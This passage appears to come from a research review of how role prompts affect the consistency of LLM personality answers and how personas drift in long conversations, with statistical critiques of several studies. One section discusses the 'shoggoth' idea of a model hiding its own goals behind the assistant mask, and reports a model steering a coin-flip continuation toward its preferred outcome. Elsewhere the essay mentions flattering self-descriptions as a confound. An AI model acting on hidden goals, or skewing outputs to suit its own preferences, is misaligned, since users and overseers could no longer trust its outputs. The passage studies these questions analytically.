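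After post-training, the answers varied 40.0% less on the Big Five and 45.1% less on self-regulation. (A figure caption in the same paper gives the drop as 60% to 66%, probably because it uses a different measure, the median absolute deviation.) The drop was significant for all six traits except agreeableness.

Part of this steadiness may arise because the post-trained models described themselves as more open and less neurotic, which moved their scores toward the ends of the scale, where they have less room to vary. But extraversion also became steadier without a significant change in its average, so the scale can't explain everything. After post-training, self-regulation was also related to all five personality traits, compared with only two before. This could reflect a coherent character, but a general habit of choosing flattering answers would produce the same pattern.

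Moore and colleagues, by contrast, found base models more consistent across different questions. Both results can be true because Moore and colleagues compared probabilities, so a steady 50-50 split counts as consistent, while Han and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly, which makes the same model look unsteady. In this invented example, two models answer two related yes-or-no questions.

| Model | "Yes" on question 1 | "Yes" on question 2 | Two runs on one question agree | Jensen-Shannon divergence between the questions |
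|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.55 | 0.45 | 50.5% | 0.007 |
| Post-trained | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 0.71 |

The base model's answers are close to random, but its probabilities hardly differ between the two questions. The post-trained model nearly always gives the same answer when asked the same question again, but it answers the two questions in opposite ways, which may be a contradiction or a sensible distinction.

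The character view is consistent with both findings. A base model's probabilities may average over many people who could be answering, which tends to keep them near the middle. A single character has firmer opinions, which can differ from one question to the next. But any training that concentrates probability on fewer answers would have the same effect, whether or not it selects a character. Calculating both measures for the same models would at least show whether the example matches what happens in practice.

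### One agent behind every role, or none

Marks and colleagues discuss several pictures of what might lie behind the assistant. In the most dramatic, the model is a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, which has its own goals and wears the assistant as a mask. A role prompt would then change only the mask, so answers in different roles should show traces of the same goals, and a role should fail when it conflicts with them. In a milder version, another humanlike character plays the assistant. If this actor is faithful to the part, its own views don't affect the answers.

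Gilg and colleagues looked for such traces by removing from the probes' predictions whatever the utilities of the trained character and the tested character could explain. If the default assistant lay beneath every role, the remainder should have resembled its preferences most. Instead, the remainder resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the default's, and Aura's and the strategist's about as much. This is evidence against a hidden agent that shares the assistant's preferences, but the test could have missed an agent with quite different goals.

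Roles also change what models write. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier correctly identified which of 43 assigned characters had produced a post or comment in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance. A single agent could still have produced these differences, just as a good actor could play 43 distinguishable parts.

Some evidence suggests that the default character's preferences spread beyond its own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to assign a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. The message ended before revealing the result. Claude continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model assigned the preferred result a probability of about 50% in most versions of the test.

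Either a hidden agent or the assistant's traits leaking into the model's other text could cause this. In both cases, a role prompt might only partly replace the default assistant's preferences. Alternatively, the model might have learned a simple mechanism for deciding when to switch characters. It would then stay in role on most questions but suddenly drop it on subjects where training had favoured another character.

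The opposite extreme is the view that the model has no agency at all. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no true voice of its own and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", although its characters can appear to have beliefs and goals. The journalist Benj Edwards, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), goes further and describes a language model as a voice "emanating from no one at all". If there isn't even a character, a role prompt is just more text that makes some continuations more likely. It may steady answers on the subjects it mentions, but there is no particular reason to expect the same on other subjects.

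The character view predicts that a role prompt will steady answers even on subjects it doesn't mention, because a description of a person implies things it doesn't state. For example, a model trained on archaic bird names also gave an outdated number of U.S. states, although this effect came from training rather than a prompt. A fair test of role prompts would describe a person without mentioning the subject of the question, then compare the spread of answers with the spread under an equally long text that describes nobody.

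Steadier answers in that test would not necessarily be accurate, because a role can lead a model to the same wrong guess about someone every time. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that giving models information about a particular participant did not improve their predictions of that person's behaviour.

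## Whether a role prompt narrows the spread of answers

Li and colleagues say that role prompts push answers toward the assigned trait and make them more consistent. They base the claim about consistency mainly on the Big Five Inventory, a 44-statement questionnaire that nine models answered with and without a role.

The four role prompts differed greatly in length. For extraversion, the prompt that only named the trait had three words, the list of adjectives had nine, and the descriptive paragraph had 68. The paragraph described an extravert with "boundless energy", and the reverse paragraph described an introvert with "limited energy".

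The descriptive paragraph produced the strongest results. It raised GPT-4's openness score from 3.40 to 5.00 and cut the spread from 1.50 to 0.00. It also raised Mixtral-8x7b's extraversion score from 2.14 to 5.00 and cut the spread from 1.12 to 0.00. These spreads measure how much a model's answers varied across the statements about one trait, not across repeated runs.

Nine models and five traits give 45 such spreads. The paragraph reduced 31 of them, increased 12 and left two unchanged. Nine of the 12 increases came from ChatGPT and Llama3-8b. Llama3-8b became less consistent on agreeableness as the description became more detailed, with a spread of 0.68 without a role, 1.17 with the bare trait, 1.70 with the adjectives and 1.91 with the paragraph.

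Prompts that only named the trait had mixed effects. GPT-4's openness score rose to 4.80, but telling it that it was extraverted lowered its extraversion score from 3.50 to 3.00, with a spread of zero. Four other models had the same result, so all five must have answered "neither agree nor disagree" throughout instead of taking on the role. Li and colleagues suggest that a single short sentence may be too abstract to have much influence.

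The paragraph didn't make the models more alike either. The standard deviation of the nine models' average scores rose on all five traits, for example from 0.52 to 0.74 on extraversion and from 0.61 to 0.92 on neuroticism. The spread on extraversion grew because seven models moved to exactly 5.00, while ChatGPT stayed at 3.00 and Llama3-8b reached only 3.50.

### Why high scores have small spreads

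A model can average 5 on a five-point scale only by scoring 5 on every statement, which makes the spread zero. More generally, the largest possible spread at a mean of $m$ is

$$\sigma_{\max}=\sqrt{(5-m)(m-1)}$$

For any score $s$ from 1 to 5, the product $(5-s)(s-1)$ can't be negative, so $s^2$ is at most $6s-5$. If the scores average $m$, the average of their squares is therefore at most $6m-5$, and subtracting $m^2$ gives a variance of at most $(5-m)(m-1)$. The variance reaches this limit when every score is 1 or 5.

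The table applies the formula to GPT-4's openness scores.

| Role prompt | Mean | Spread across items | Largest possible spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 1.50 | 1.96 |
| Bare trait | 4.80 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Adjectives | 3.60 | 0.92 | 1.91 |
| Paragraph | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reverse paragraph | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

With the bare trait, the real limit on the spread is even lower than the formula suggests. Ten whole-number scores can average 4.80 only if they are nine 5s and a 3, with a spread of 0.60, or eight 5s and two 4s, with a spread of 0.40. GPT-4's spread was 0.60, the largest its mean allowed, so the rise in the mean was enough to force the drop from 1.50.

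The adjectives are a better test because the mean hardly moved and the answers still had plenty of room to vary. The spread fell from 1.50 to 0.92. But three 5s and seven 3s would produce the same mean and spread, so GPT-4 may simply have given more neutral answers.

Most of the reductions under the paragraph prompt have the same problem. The new mean was exactly 5.00 in 21 of the 31 cases and above 4.5 in another eight. In one of the remaining two, ChatGPT's conscientiousness, every score was 3. In the other, Mixtral-8x22b's neuroticism, the mean rose from 1.25 to 3.50 while the spread fell from 0.66 to 0.50. This is the clearest case of a real narrowing, though a modest one, because scores have more room to vary near the middle of the scale. Half the scores must have been 3s and half 4s, so the model scored as only mildly neurotic.

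A model that scores 5 on every statement is answering consistently, as a strongly extraverted person should. But the mean of 5 already shows that every score was 5, so the zero spread is not separate evidence that the role steadied the model.

The reverse paragraph is a useful comparison because it has the same structure and a similar amount of detail. It narrowed 22 of the 45 spreads, widened 20 and left three unchanged, so detail alone doesn't seem to make a model's answers more uniform.

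The direction of the role seems to matter more. Without a role, the models mostly described themselves as agreeable, conscientious and calm. Counting both paragraphs, roles that made the character more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted, open or calm narrowed the spread in 33 of 45 cases, compared with 20 of 45 for roles that did the opposite. Roles of the first kind usually push scores further in the direction they already lean, toward the end of the scale, while the opposite roles have to pull them back across the middle.

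### Models that agree or disagree with everything

Some of the large spreads probably come from models that gave nearly the same answer to every statement. Li and colleagues published only averages and spreads, but in a few cases these are enough to work out the individual scores.

Under the reverse paragraph, GPT-4's nine conscientiousness scores must have been five 1s and four 5s. Their mean was 2.78, so they add up to 25. Their spread was 1.99, the largest possible at that mean, so every score was a 1 or a 5, and only five 1s and four 5s give that total.

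That split matches the scoring key for the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, which lists five forward statements about conscientiousness, such as "Does a thorough job", and four reverse-keyed ones, such as "Tends to be lazy". If the four 5s belong to the reverse-keyed statements, the scores can be read in two ways, because Li and colleagues don't say whether they converted those answers before averaging.

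| GPT-4's conscientiousness score | If reverse-keyed answers were converted | If they were not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.78 (spread 1.99), reverse paragraph | It disagreed with all nine statements | It answered in role |
| 5.00 (spread 0.00), paragraph | It answered in role | It agreed with all nine statements |

Whether or not the answers were converted, GPT-4 gave the same answer to every statement under one of the two prompts. The scores without a role suggest that Li and colleagues did convert the answers. Llama3-70b averaged 4.78 on conscientiousness, with seven scores of 5 and two of 4. If those scores were unconverted, the model agreed that it was careless, disorganised, lazy and easily distracted, as well as thorough and reliable.

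GPT-4 therefore probably rejected both statements that it was thorough and statements that it was lazy. One explanation is that the role stopped it from claiming virtues but didn't overcome its tendency to deny faults. GPT-4 didn't reject everything under every reverse paragraph, since its low scores on extraversion (1.25) and neuroticism (1.00) look like answers given in role.

Llama3-8b seems to have done the opposite. Under the extraversion paragraph, its scores had a mean of 3.50 and a spread of 1.94, which requires five 5s and three 1s. The scale has five forward and three reverse-keyed statements, so the model probably agreed strongly with all eight, including both "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet". Its agreeableness scores under the paragraph must have been four 5s, a 4 and four 1s, which also fits agreement with every statement.

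This changes the meaning of the rise from 0.68 to 1.91. Llama3-8b's answers contradicted each other, but they may have been very repeatable, because a model that always agrees will give the same answers next time. The spread across items can't distinguish constant agreement from random answering. Only the individual answers, before conversion, could show whether the model always agreed.

#### When the role prompt contains the answers

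The prompts also overlap with the questionnaire. The five forward statements about extraversion describe someone who is talkative, full of energy, enthusiastic, assertive and outgoing. The nine-word adjective prompt mentions all five qualities. The reverse paragraph calls the character "reserved" and "quiet", words that also appear in two of the reverse-keyed statements.

A model that has just read "You are talkative" can agree that it "is talkative" without having a settled personality, because the role prompt has supplied a correct answer. The item then works more like a reading comprehension question. This would make one answer much more probable than the others, so the model should give it more consistently. But that wouldn't show that the role steadies answers about anything the prompt leaves out.

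### What happens when the questions change order

Measuring spread separately for each statement avoids the problem of contradictory statements. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's answer to each statement changed when they shuffled the questionnaire. They tested about two dozen open models, from 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, on the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of darker traits such as narcissism.

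The models answered one statement at a time, with earlier questions and answers still in the conversation. Tosato and colleagues shuffled the statements into 250 random orders, which changed what a model had read and written before each one. They mostly kept the temperature at 0, so sampling added little variation.

Larger models gave steadier answers. Similarly, *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests, reports an earlier finding that personality scores became more reliable with size within Google's Flan-PaLM family. But even models with over 400 billion parameters had spreads above 0.4. A model would have a spread of 0.4 on a statement if it answered 4 in 80% of the orders and 5 in the rest. That order effect is noticeable but too small to suggest a change of personality.

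Tosato and colleagues go further and suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they tested only questionnaire answers, and their human figures describe differences between people, not how one person's answers change when the questions are shuffled. The scale-end problem may also account for some of the improvement with size, because larger models scored higher on desirable traits and lower on undesirable ones.

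Models' answers varied somewhat more on statements where the models were less certain of the next token. The correlation between uncertainty and spread was 0.354, so uncertainty accounts for about an eighth of the variation in spread. Near-ties between answers may contribute to the order effect, but they probably aren't the main cause.

The instability is unlikely to arise because the statements make little sense for a machine. When the researchers rewrote them for language models, so that "Is talkative" became "I generate lengthy, detailed responses", the answers varied more.

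#### Four detailed roles

Tosato and colleagues compared the ordinary assistant with a Buddhist monk, a teacher and two characters based on psychiatric criteria, one for antisocial personality disorder and one for schizophrenia. The monk and the teacher gave steadier answers than the assistant. The schizophrenia character gave less steady answers, and the antisocial character didn't differ significantly from the assistant. According to the paper's abstract, "misaligned" characters were more variable, but this is true only of the schizophrenia character.

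These results resemble the pattern in Li and colleagues' data. The monk and the teacher scored even lower than the assistant on undesirable traits, which left their scores less room to vary. The schizophrenia character scored lower on desirable traits and higher on undesirable ones, so its scores moved away from the assistant's usual extremes and had more room to vary. This may explain some of the differences in spread, but the antisocial character's scores shifted in the same directions as the schizophrenia character's without a clear change in spread, so the content of the role probably matters too.

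The experiment shows that a detailed role doesn't always make answers steadier. It doesn't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the character, because each role described a different person.

#### Written reasoning, rewording and earlier answers

Tosato and colleagues found that having models reason before answering made no significant overall difference to the spread of answers on the original questionnaires, although the smallest and largest models varied more with reasoning on. On the rewritten statements, reasoning significantly increased the spread. The models gave different justifications for the same statement on different runs, and these led to different answers.

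This result is weaker evidence against reasoning than the study's summary suggests. The researchers ran the reasoning experiments at temperature 0.6 and everything else at 0. If their comparison without reasoning also ran at 0, some of the extra variation is sampling noise.

For models under 50 billion parameters, rewording the statements changed the answers less than shuffling them did, while for larger models rewording had the bigger effect. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made smaller models less steady and larger ones steadier. The larger group had only four models, so the contrast may not hold for others. Still, a researcher who tests only one kind of change could reach the wrong conclusion about which model is steadier.

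### More detail about the same person

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, ran a cleaner test of detail by keeping each character the same and changing only the amount of detail in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 answered a 120-item personality questionnaire as each of five invented people, about 300 times from a full profile and about 300 times from a version with some of the content removed, at a temperature of 0.7.

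The researchers report that the full profiles gave steadier results for all five people, but their measure is hard to interpret. For each run, they calculated the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the five trait scores lie from their average after adjusting for how much they normally vary. They then compared how much these distances varied with each type of profile. For one person, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.338 with the short profile and 0.245 with the full one.

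The adjustment removes most of the information about the size of the spread. A fuller profile might halve the variation in every trait, for example. If the researchers adjusted each set of runs by its own variation, the distances would then stay the same. In that case, a lower coefficient would reflect the shape of the distribution, not how tightly the scores cluster.

Another part of the study gives better evidence. Bai and colleagues mixed the results for two people and had software sort them into two groups, without labels showing which person each result belonged to. For one pair, the sorting scored 0.08 with the short profiles and 0.92 with the full profiles, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance between the centres of the two groups grew only from 2.00 to 2.57, and the researchers attribute most of the improvement to tighter groups.

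In the other four pairs, the software could already tell the two people apart with the short profiles, scoring at least 0.95. Extra detail mattered most when the short profiles made two people look alike. This fits the character view, which holds that a fuller profile rules out more of the people the model might play. However, the experiment used one model and didn't test whether an equally long profile of irrelevant facts would have the same effect.

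#### Asking for a stable personality without naming one

A role prompt can also instruct a model to be consistent without specifying what to be consistent about. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, wrote ten such prompts, including "Maintain a fixed set of personality traits as you respond to the questionnaire." They added one prompt at a time to the same questions and measured how much three small models' scores changed from prompt to prompt. In a separate test, they reworded the questions.

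On a 50-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Qwen-2.5-7B's neuroticism score had a spread of 11.2 points across the ten role lines and 18.1 across rewordings of the questions. For openness, the spreads were 4.1 and 6.4. One test changed the role line and the other changed the wording, so the smaller spreads don't show that the role lines steadied the model. Ma and colleagues suggest that rewording altered the questions more. But even prompts that name no trait can shift the score, so a single role line can't establish the effect of a role.

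Ma and colleagues also found larger spreads for traits with lower scores, which they interpret as greater uncertainty when a trait is weak. However, many of these "low" scores were near the middle of the scale. Qwen, for example, averaged 45 for neuroticism and 82.5 for openness. Scores near the middle have more room to vary, so the pattern may have little to do with weak traits. But this can't fully explain the larger spreads, because all the spreads were far below the maximum possible.

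### When there is little variation to remove

If a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, a role can't make it much steadier. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how personality scores change with context, measured each model five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation. This agrees with Contreras's results on repeated questions. A study of role prompts can therefore find very steady answers even if the role did nothing to steady them.

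*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) shows that answers given in a role can be steady. Six models played patients and filled in an eating disorder questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For five of the models, the standard deviation averaged 2% to 4% of the mean score. In 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the model gave the same score all 50 times.

The study's controls suggest that a role may bring models into agreement with one another by settling whom they should describe, even if each model was already steady. Without a persona, the models disagreed, and their scores covered nearly the whole scale. When four models played a healthy person, their scores clustered near the bottom. In Li and colleagues' results, scores converged only among the models that followed the role. The healthy character's low scores also left little room for disagreement, so a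 patient with moderate symptoms would be a harder test.

### What a fair test would control

Li and colleagues did not compare role prompts with equally long texts that describe nobody, such as a description of a building. That comparison would show how much prompt length alone affects the spread of answers. Another group could receive one of Ma and colleagues' instructions to answer consistently, which would separate the effect of describing a person from the effect of asking for stable answers.

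The role should also call for a score away from the ends of the scale. *Stable Personas* (2026) already assigns low, moderate and high levels of a trait, and attributes some of the small changes at the low level to scores being near the bottom of the scale. But if the target is exactly 3, a model that ignores the role and always answers "neither agree nor disagree" would still match it.

Target scores of 2 and 4 on a five-point scale leave room for answers to vary. Scores with a mean of 4 can have a standard deviation of up to 1.73, so the mean alone would not explain a small spread. Reverse-keyed statements would reveal whether a model had simply answered 4 throughout.

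The statements should be new and should not repeat words from the role prompt. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) warns that models may have memorised the wording of standard questionnaires and their scoring rules. A model could then produce a consistent extraverted profile by recognising the test.

Researchers would need to repeat each statement in three ways (unchanged, reworded and shuffled), report the spread for each separately, and publish the raw answers. They should include statements on which the model's answers already vary without a role.

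## Whether a role holds across conversations and within long ones

A model given a role prompt can play the same character at the start of every conversation and still lose that character twenty messages later. *Stable Personas* tested consistency both across and within conversations, using traits that an observer can notice. Its role prompts described an adult with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms, such as losing focus and interrupting people.

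### The same role in fresh conversations

In the first experiment, seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, described a typical workday and rated themselves on a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Each of the seven did this 50 times for each of three versions of every role prompt, and 50 times with no role. Three language models that had not seen the role prompt then rated the same traits from each description. Five psychologists also rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average scores closely matched those of the three models.

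The spreads in the table cover differences between models, prompt versions and repeated runs.

| Role | Self-report mean | Self-report spread | Observer mean | Observer spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.70 | 4.45 | 2.19 | 1.75 |
| Low | 1.22 | 1.51 | 0.35 | 1.88 |
| Moderate | 18.50 | 3.99 | 15.60 | 3.82 |
| High | 29.00 | 2.59 | 20.00 | 2.71 |

The assigned level explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% in observer ratings. High percentages are likely when the levels are set this far apart. If the three roles had averaged 14, 18 and 22 on the self-report, with the same spread within each role, the assigned level would have explained only about 56% of the variance, even though each character would have been just as steady.

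The role's clearest effect was to make different models describe the same sort of person. The self-report spread without a role, 4.45, is larger than the other three, but just over half of that variance comes from differences between the models' averages, which ranged from 7.9 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 17.9 for Claude. Within single models, the high role narrowed the spread for three and widened it for four. Claude's, for example, rose from 0.88 to 1.21. This comparison slightly favors the no-role condition, because the role's spread also covers three versions of the prompt.

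The way the prompt expressed the role also affected self-reports more than its 0.5% share of the variance suggests. The moderate role averaged 21.1 when the prompt used words such as "sometimes" and 15.1 when it gave the traits as 3 out of 7, but for the high role, the numerical version produced the higher average. These opposite differences partly cancelled out because the analysis estimated one overall effect for each version.

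### The same role after eighteen turns

In the second experiment, each model talked in role with a neutral partner for 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in the questionnaire and the observers rated what it had said so far.

Self-reports hardly changed between turn 6 and turn 18, with the high role averaging 28.2 and then 28.4, and the moderate role averaging 16.8 both times. Observer ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high role and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one. The spread of observer ratings for the high role grew from 2.49 to 3.87. In that role, GPT 5.1's observer rating fell the most (5.5 points), and Claude's was among those that fell least (1.6 points).

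The two measures probably diverge because the role prompt remains in the model's context. A questionnaire item about restlessness cues the model to use the prompt's line "You frequently feel inner restlessness", while ordinary conversation provides no such cue. A stable self-report therefore shows that the model can still describe the character, even if it has largely stopped playing it. *SPASM* (2026) could miss the same decline, because it measures drift by asking questions about the role during a conversation and comparing the answers with those given before the conversation began.

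The fall in observer ratings could have simpler explanations. The conversation may have moved away from subjects that bring out the symptoms, or the observers may judge long texts differently from short ones. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) addressed the second possibility in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* by having four models rate only the latest four turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with moderate or high ADHD symptoms, talking to a friend about their school day. Over 28 turns, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54.

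The friend's instructions kept the conversation on lectures, group work and homework, so a change of subject can't easily explain such a large drop. But a student who has already talked about a lost worksheet has less reason to bring it up again. Without ratings of real students in similar conversations, it is hard to say how much decline is normal.

### Does a visible history show a trait or copying?

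Earlier turns can also make answers steadier. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire, presenting each item either on its own or with all the earlier questions and answers in view. They ran each version three times while changing one thing, such as the order of the options, and counted the items that got the same score in all three runs. The table gives some of the results.

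| Model | What changed between runs | Same score, items asked alone | Same score, earlier answers in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Option order | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Instructions | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instructions | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Temperature | 40.0% | 24.2% |

Conversation history usually made answers more consistent, with exceptions mostly in smaller models. This partly agrees with Tosato and colleagues, who found that it made large models more consistent and small ones less so.

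To test whether the models were copying their earlier answers, Sandhan and colleagues replaced all of those answers in the history with "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", an option the models had chosen only two or three times in 120 items. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B then switched to it completely, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times.

For Gemini and the small Llama, then, agreement with earlier answers is weak evidence of a trait. Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models drew on an intrinsic personality as well as the history. The GPT models' other answers did not follow the planted ones, but a habit of choosing flattering answers would have the same effect. The experiment also used the same question order in all three runs, so a few matching answers at the start could have led to matching answers in the rest of the run.

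The same researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the roles of 32 fictional characters. Keeping the conversation history made the portrayals much more repeatable but only slightly more accurate. The share of identical answers rose from about 35% to 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for GPT-4. The average error against people's ratings of the characters fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5 and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4, compared with 8.21 for random answers.

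In a long role-play, copying could work in either direction. Replies in character give the model examples to follow, but so do its lapses.

### Drift toward the default character, and away from it

When a role fades, the model's usual character tends to replace it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point. As the dialogues grew longer, the models' Big Five personality scores moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model with no role.

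The wording also changed, with 41% fewer word patterns distinguishing replies in role from ordinary ones. After 102 rounds of playing Lestat, Gemma 3 27B answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

Roles faded faster when the user asked for recipes or travel plans than when the user interviewed the character about its life. Larger models lost less of the role, though even the largest lost some.

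These trait scores changed, unlike the self-reports in the ADHD experiment. This could be because the dialogues here were far longer, or because the models answered open interview questions scored by a judge model instead of picking numbers.

The default character can drift as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models' internal activity during conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when a user worked through emotional problems or asked about AI self-awareness. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tested 23 models in much longer sessions, did find drift in coding. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed.

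### Why roles fade

One proposed cause is fading attention. To produce each token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A role prompt at the start therefore competes with a growing conversation. If the prompt has $n$ tokens, the conversation has $N$, and each prompt token scores $d$ higher than each conversation token, the prompt's share of the attention is

$$\text{share}=\frac{n\,e^{d}}{n\,e^{d}+N}$$

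With a prompt of 150 tokens and no advantage in score ($d=0$), the prompt's share is 20% after 600 tokens of conversation and 2.4% after 6,000. With $d=2$, it falls from 65% to 16%. These figures show only the direction of the effect, because real models compute many sets of weights at once and a small share can still carry the information a reply needs.

Kenneth Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that created the 2024 benchmark, proposed this explanation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that they found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other. Their remedy, as Leins and colleagues describe it, changes the model's calculations so that the opening prompt always gets a minimum share of attention.

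Fading attention is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the steady self-reports show that models can still use the prompt after 18 turns. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that task-oriented dialogues weakened a role more than interviews of the same length, so the content of the conversation matters too.

A second explanation is that training has reinforced the assistant more than any other character, so the model returns to it when the role prompt's influence weakens. This explains why the model drifts toward the assistant in particular, which fading attention alone does not. The two explanations are compatible, but neither readily explains why the assistant itself drifts in conversations about emotional problems.

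Training models to be agreeable may add to the problem. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated patients with depression can become cheerful after a single exchange. When two models talk to each other, they may also lose track of who is speaking. *SPASM* relabels the transcript for each model to mark which lines are its own. This confusion can't be the main cause in the long dialogues with Lestat and HAL, because the user's side was a prepared list of questions.

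### What reminders can restore

Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of reminder in their school-day conversations. They sent two kinds either on a fixed schedule or whenever the ratings had drifted far enough, and the third only after drift. Average ratings at turn 4 were between 26.2 and 27.5 in every group.

| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average rating at turn 28 |
|---|---|---|
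| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its role | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The whole role prompt again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| A new instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 87% | 18.9 |

The percentages cover only the decline after turn 8, when the reminders began. Sending reminders only after drift appeared worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

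The results also suggest that the attention account is incomplete. On the fixed schedule, the model received its whole role prompt again just before one of the two replies in the final rating, yet the average was still only half its turn 4 level. If distance from the prompt were the only problem, repeating the prompt should have restored more of the character.

In the most successful remedy, another model compared the latest ratings with those at turn 4 and wrote instructions to correct the difference. But the same questionnaire items guided the corrections and measured their success, so the role-playing model may have learned to display the listed symptoms without becoming a more convincing student. The corrections also aimed to restore the character as the model first played it, which may not have matched the role prompt. Repeating the whole prompt is less effective but much simpler, and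 doesn't have this problem.

*ContextEcho* found that a prompt restating how the assistant should behave moved every tested model back toward its usual manner. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, did not reliably reset the assistant's character.

### Training a model to stay in role

Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their models of the role at every step, but the models still departed from it. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the role prompt and whether it contradicted earlier replies. In casual conversation, Llama 3.1 8B was much more consistent with its earlier replies than with its role, scoring 0.992 on the first measure and 0.619 on the second, where 1 is perfect.

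They then trained this model with reinforcement learning, rewarding replies that fitted the role. Ordinary supervised training gives a model examples to imitate but, as *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) points out, doesn't explicitly punish lapses. Agreement with the role rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients, and stayed high as conversations grew longer. Reinforcement learning also beat supervised training on all three tasks.

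The judge's measure served as both the reward and the main test, which tends to inflate the result, although human ratings of ten dialogues also showed an improvement. A patient whose therapy is working ought to change during the conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that their training may penalise this.

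## Whether answers follow the assigned role or the model's defaults

A model told to play a pessimist could give the same cheerful answers every time. Those answers would be consistent but wrong for the role. Tracking, which is how close a model's answers come to the assigned tendency, therefore has to be measured separately from their spread.

Suppose a role should score 2 on a five-point item, and two models each answer five times in that role.

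| Model | Answers | Mean | Spread over repeats | Average squared distance from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.4 |

The last column combines two kinds of error. For answers $s$ with mean $\bar{s}$ and spread $\sigma$, and a target $t$,

$$\overline{(s-t)^2}=\sigma^2+(\bar{s}-t)^2$$

Model A's answers are always two points off target, so repeating the question and averaging the answers won't reduce its error. Averaging does remove Model B's error, which comes entirely from its answers varying around the target.

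To interpret Model A's 4, a tester also needs to know what the model answers without a role. If it still answers 4, the role didn't change its answer, but if it normally answers 5, the role moved it a third of the way to the target. If the target had been 4, a model that answers 4 by default could have matched it while ignoring the role. A test of whether answers follow the role therefore needs roles whose target answers differ from the model's default.

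### What shapes the answers besides the role

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters four kinds of role: a mood (happy or sad), an occupation, a personality and a political position. In each role, the models filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, answered open questions, and held short conversations. GPT-4o judged everything except the questionnaires, labelling each text for all four characteristics, including those not specified in the role.

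The researchers measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 when all of a character's texts get the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly spread. With two labels, a 90–10 split gives 0.47. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Characteristic judged | Mood role | Occupation role | Personality role | Political role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Occupation | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
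| Personality | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Politics | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Assigning the model an occupation or a political position made that characteristic much more consistent. But its mood was just as consistent when the role gave only an occupation as when it specified a mood, and its personality was, if anything, less consistent when the role specified one. A model that is cheerful and agreeable by default can show those traits consistently without being assigned them.

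Entropy doesn't measure whether a model followed its role, since a "sad" character who always writes happily has an entropy of 0, the same as one who always writes sadly. Reusens and colleagues therefore also checked which labels the characters received, and identified three influences.

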